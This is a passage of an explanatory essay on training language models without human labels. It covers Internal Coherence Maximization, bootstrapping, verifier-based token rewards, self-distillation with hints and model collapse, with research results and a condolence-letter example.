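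The comparison also used only 5,000 human labels, which cost $5,000 to $50,000 at $1 to $10 each. The experiment shows that a model can replace a purchase of that size, but not whether it can replace a much larger one, such as the roughly 280 times as many labels Meta collected for Llama 2. People also chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest", and Wen and colleagues expect developers to keep writing such principles and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

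### The hidden preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only the correct choice contained the word "sun". They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

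Labels that always favor poems about the sun would be perfectly consistent, but so would labels that favor rhyming poems or shorter ones. Coherence alone cannot choose between these rules, so the search settles on the one most salient in the pretrained model. It therefore cannot discover a preference that exists only in particular people, because the model must already represent the preference.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give this idea a mathematical form. They define the coherence of a set of labels as

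$$\chi = \sum_{i} \log_2 P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{i-1},y_{i-1})\big)$$

This resembles ICM's first term, except that the model predicts each label only from those before it. The negative of $\chi$ is the number of bits needed to store the labels using the model's predictions, so the most coherent labels are also the most compressible. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that favour compressible labels, the one whose model most closely approximates the process that produced the true labels has the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy. In their view, the pretrained model already contains the supervision, and the search only extracts it.

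Most people agree that a condolence letter should mention the death and should not blame the person who died for smoking. The internet contains plenty of evidence of this, so a pretrained model has probably learned it. The model cannot have learned there that one particular company wants every such letter signed by the whole team, but the company could add that rule to the task description at almost no cost. Human labels are harder to do without when people recognise what they like but cannot describe it.

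### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 judgements sampled from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral opinions, each model's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time. Three of the four models did slightly better after training on their own labels than on human ones.

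Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, varied with the kind of judgement. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant. The pleasantness questions often depend on small differences, such as whether a game of hide-and-seek made a child laugh or tired him out for a nap.

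The method also reduced some biases. Alizadeh and colleagues tested statements about whether people from 213 social groups have, or should have, various human rights. The models' own labels were wrong for 4.1% of the statements, compared with 9.9% for the same models' chat versions. The improvements were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

These tests favour the method because they focus on judgements that people share. ETHICS excludes ambiguous cases, and its raters lived in the United States, Canada and Britain. High agreement with such labels shows that a model has learned a common view, but not whose view it would adopt where people disagree, for example on whether a condolence letter should mention God.

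### When another pattern stands out more

ICM's search may be more elaborate than necessary. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets. In one, called bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels in the prompt, and repeats. Bootstrapping is much cheaper to run than ICM, and according to Anthropic, its labels are often about as accurate.

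Some of the same researchers then looked for conditions under which such methods fail. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested bootstrapping and several methods that read a model's internal activity, but not ICM. No method was reliable on all of their tests.

In one test, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Agreement is apparently more salient to a model than punctuation, and the methods follow whichever feature is most salient.

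Naming the desired quality did not always produce labels for that quality. When Canavan and colleagues asked for labels of political statements' factual accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Similarly, a developer who asks which of two condolence letters is more sincere could get labels for which is more emotional.

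The methods were also overconfident. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Their labels would not show the kind of disagreement that a two-to-one human vote does.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because a developer without human labels has nothing to compare the model's labels with. For ordinary preferences, a developer can afford to check a small sample. One hundred human labels cost $100 to $1,000 and are enough to estimate agreement to within about ten percentage points, which would distinguish labels that match people 70% of the time from the random ones in the sun-poem test. The check does not help with tasks that people cannot judge, which are the tasks these methods were mainly designed for.

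### Rewards from word probabilities

Several methods turn a language model's token probabilities directly into a reward. The simplest rewards the model for being confident in its own answers. Another samples many answers and rewards those that match the majority. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used majority voting to raise a small model's accuracy at three-digit multiplication from 79% to 95%. Majority voting cannot work on condolence letters, because it needs answers that can match exactly and no two letters would be the same.

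Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the probabilities from a second model, called the verifier. The reward for each token is

$$r_t = \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier and the other symbols are as before. An answer scores well if the verifier finds it unsurprising. GRPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

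This method is close to on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores text that a student model generates. It needs no labels, but the verifier in the main experiments was an instruction-tuned model that Google had already paid to train as an assistant, so the preferences still come from outside the model being trained.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and had two leading AI models judge the answers. The trained models beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. Gorbett and Shirazi describe the result for one Olmo model as matching DPO, but their model won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with the DPO version. Their model and the DPO version had closer win rates against a third model, at 36.2% and 37.6%.

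They also varied the source of the reward for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The table gives its win rates against its starting version and against the Qwen developers' instruction-tuned version.

| Source of the reward | Against starting version | Against instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier with random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| The model's own confidence | 58.0% | 16.0% |
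| The starting model as verifier | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| A larger model from another family | 70.0% | 34.0% |

Rewarding confidence worked little better than using an uninformative verifier on the first measure, and worse on the second. Much of the benefit therefore came from the second model.

The reward can still favour clichés. After "I am sorry for your", a verifier might give "loss" a probability of 95%, for a reward of −0.05. After "I can take over your", it might give "Thursday" only 2%, for a reward of −3.9. The most specific and useful word in the letter would then get the lowest reward. Gorbett and Shirazi recognise that the policy could drift towards the verifier's most typical answers. They did not see this happen, but they did not test long training runs.

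### Teaching a model with its own hints

Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The student writes an answer from the prompt alone. The model then reads the same answer again with a hint added to the prompt, and its new probabilities serve as the teacher's. In the simplest version, the training signal for each token is

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

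where $\pi$ is the model and $h$ is the hint. This is the signal from on-policy distillation, with the hinted model as the teacher. If the hint is "offer practical help and do not explain grief", the word "stages" becomes less probable, so training discourages it. With enough such corrections, the model learns to write as if it had read the hint.

Lambert describes how the software company Cursor used this approach for its coding model Composer 2.5. A judging prompt listed common bugs, and when the model found one in its own work, it inserted a hint about how to avoid that bug. Cursor combined this with other training signals, including whether the code was correct.

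The new information comes from the hint, which has to be supplied somehow. In programming, a failed test can provide the hint automatically. For condolence letters, it would have to come from a written principle, a good example or a reader's complaint. One hint can correct hundreds of tokens, so writing hints could be an efficient use of human effort, but Lambert's examples are coding and a toy task of reversing strings.

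### Errors and habits that feed on themselves

A model that learns from its own judgements can also become more certain of its mistakes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model. Putting that reward into the earlier formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

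where $\pi_t$ is the model at round $t$ and $\beta$ again limits how far it moves. Suppose a model can write only three condolence letters, and $\beta$ is 1, so each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%.

| Letter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 66% | 87% | 98% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| C | 20% | 11% | 2% | 0.1% |

The reward contains no information about what readers want, so the training is the same whichever letter is best. Three rounds of training have improved the model without any labels if A is the best letter, but they have almost eliminated the best letter if it is C.

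Models can lose variety even when training uses no reward. If 1% of a model's letters are humorous and a developer trains the next model on 100 of its letters, there is a 37% chance that none of them is humorous. The next model will probably write fewer humorous letters, and later models may stop writing them altogether. Researchers use the term model collapse for this repeated loss of rare content together with the build-up of small errors.

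Lambert replies that collapse mostly occurs when developers train a model on its own unfiltered and repetitive output. Strict filtering, added human data and the other precautions for distillation largely prevent it. In the example, keeping a few humorous human-written letters in every training set would preserve that style.

Filtering is less effective at removing a preference that the filter shares. Yuan and colleagues' model selected its own best answers in every round, and its answers still grew longer. Wen and colleagues found that a model learned more from its own labels than from labels with the same number of random errors. They suspect this is because its own labels fit its existing understanding better. If so, its own errors would fit that understanding too, and a filter based on the same model would tend to miss them.
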